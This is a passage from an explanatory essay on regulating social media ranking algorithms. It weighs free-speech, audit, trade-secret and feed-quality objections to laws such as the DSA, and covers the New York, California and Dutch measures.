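In the United States, the main legal objection is that ranking posts is a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court's majority that platforms make "expressive choices" when they decide which posts to show and in what order. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (Withrow and Weissmann, 2025), a paper for the think tank R Street, concludes that regulating algorithms means regulating speech. Diab is more cautious, because the court sent the cases back without deciding them and several justices thought some algorithms might not be expressive. Diab expects courts to reject laws that dictate how a company ranks posts, but sees a stronger case for laws that add a choice without changing the company's own feed.

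Duties to explain also raise a free-speech problem, since they force a company to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. American courts tend to be more tolerant of rules that require plain factual disclosures. A rule that makes a platform disclose that comments raise a video's ranking should therefore be easier to defend than one that makes it state what it considers harmful.

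Withrow and Weissmann also worry that officials could use audits to put pressure on platforms. They cite a Massachusetts bill that would require outside audits of how algorithms deliver content to minors, and fear that companies would respond by hosting less speech. China's rules show that a government can use the same law to require explanations and content it favours. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by limiting auditors to questions that do not require an opinion on any post, such as whether an explanation is true and whether a control works.

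Companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help spammers. Luria accepts that these concerns probably have some merit, but thinks platforms could reveal much more than they do now without doing harm. The objections apply mainly to publishing exact weights, as *Better Feeds* proposes. A confidential audit would avoid most of these problems and still detect false explanations.

Rules designed for large social networks may also not suit other services. Withrow and Weissmann criticise the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2021, which would have required even the hiking app AllTrails to offer an alternative that did not use personal data. They argue that an app that can't recommend nearby trails is useless. But the bill made an exception for data that people explicitly provide for the purpose, so AllTrails could have asked hikers for their location.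 A more convincing objection is the burden on small companies, which the DSA reduces by applying Article 38 only to the largest platforms.

Uniform rules can also make feeds worse. Besides favouring frequent posters, chronological feeds may expose people to more abuse and more political and untrustworthy posts, according to *Fixing the Feeds*. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* cites more favourable evidence from experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in which changes to the feed reduced uncivil content and time spent without affecting polarisation. The usefulness of a chronological feed also depends heavily on whom a person follows, so it may suit someone who follows 50 friends but be of little use to a new user who follows nobody.

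This is a good argument against imposing one kind of feed on everyone, and it should worry supporters of the New York and California laws. A child whose feed can't be personalised may see fewer videos about extreme dieting, but that child also can't get a feed tailored to avoid them. The argument is much weaker against the Dutch order, which kept the profiled feed available to everyone who wanted it.

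Withrow and Weissmann prefer to rely on competition, tools for customising feeds, and digital literacy lessons in school. Bluesky shows that a market for customised feeds can exist, but MySky's 60,000 daily users are a tiny fraction of Instagram's audience. Lessons can teach children how a feed works, though no trial has yet shown that they change how children use it. The judge in the Meta case had a similar worry about parental controls. According to the Daily Journal, she asked how the restrictions would apply to teenagers whose parents were unwilling or unable to monitor their accounts.
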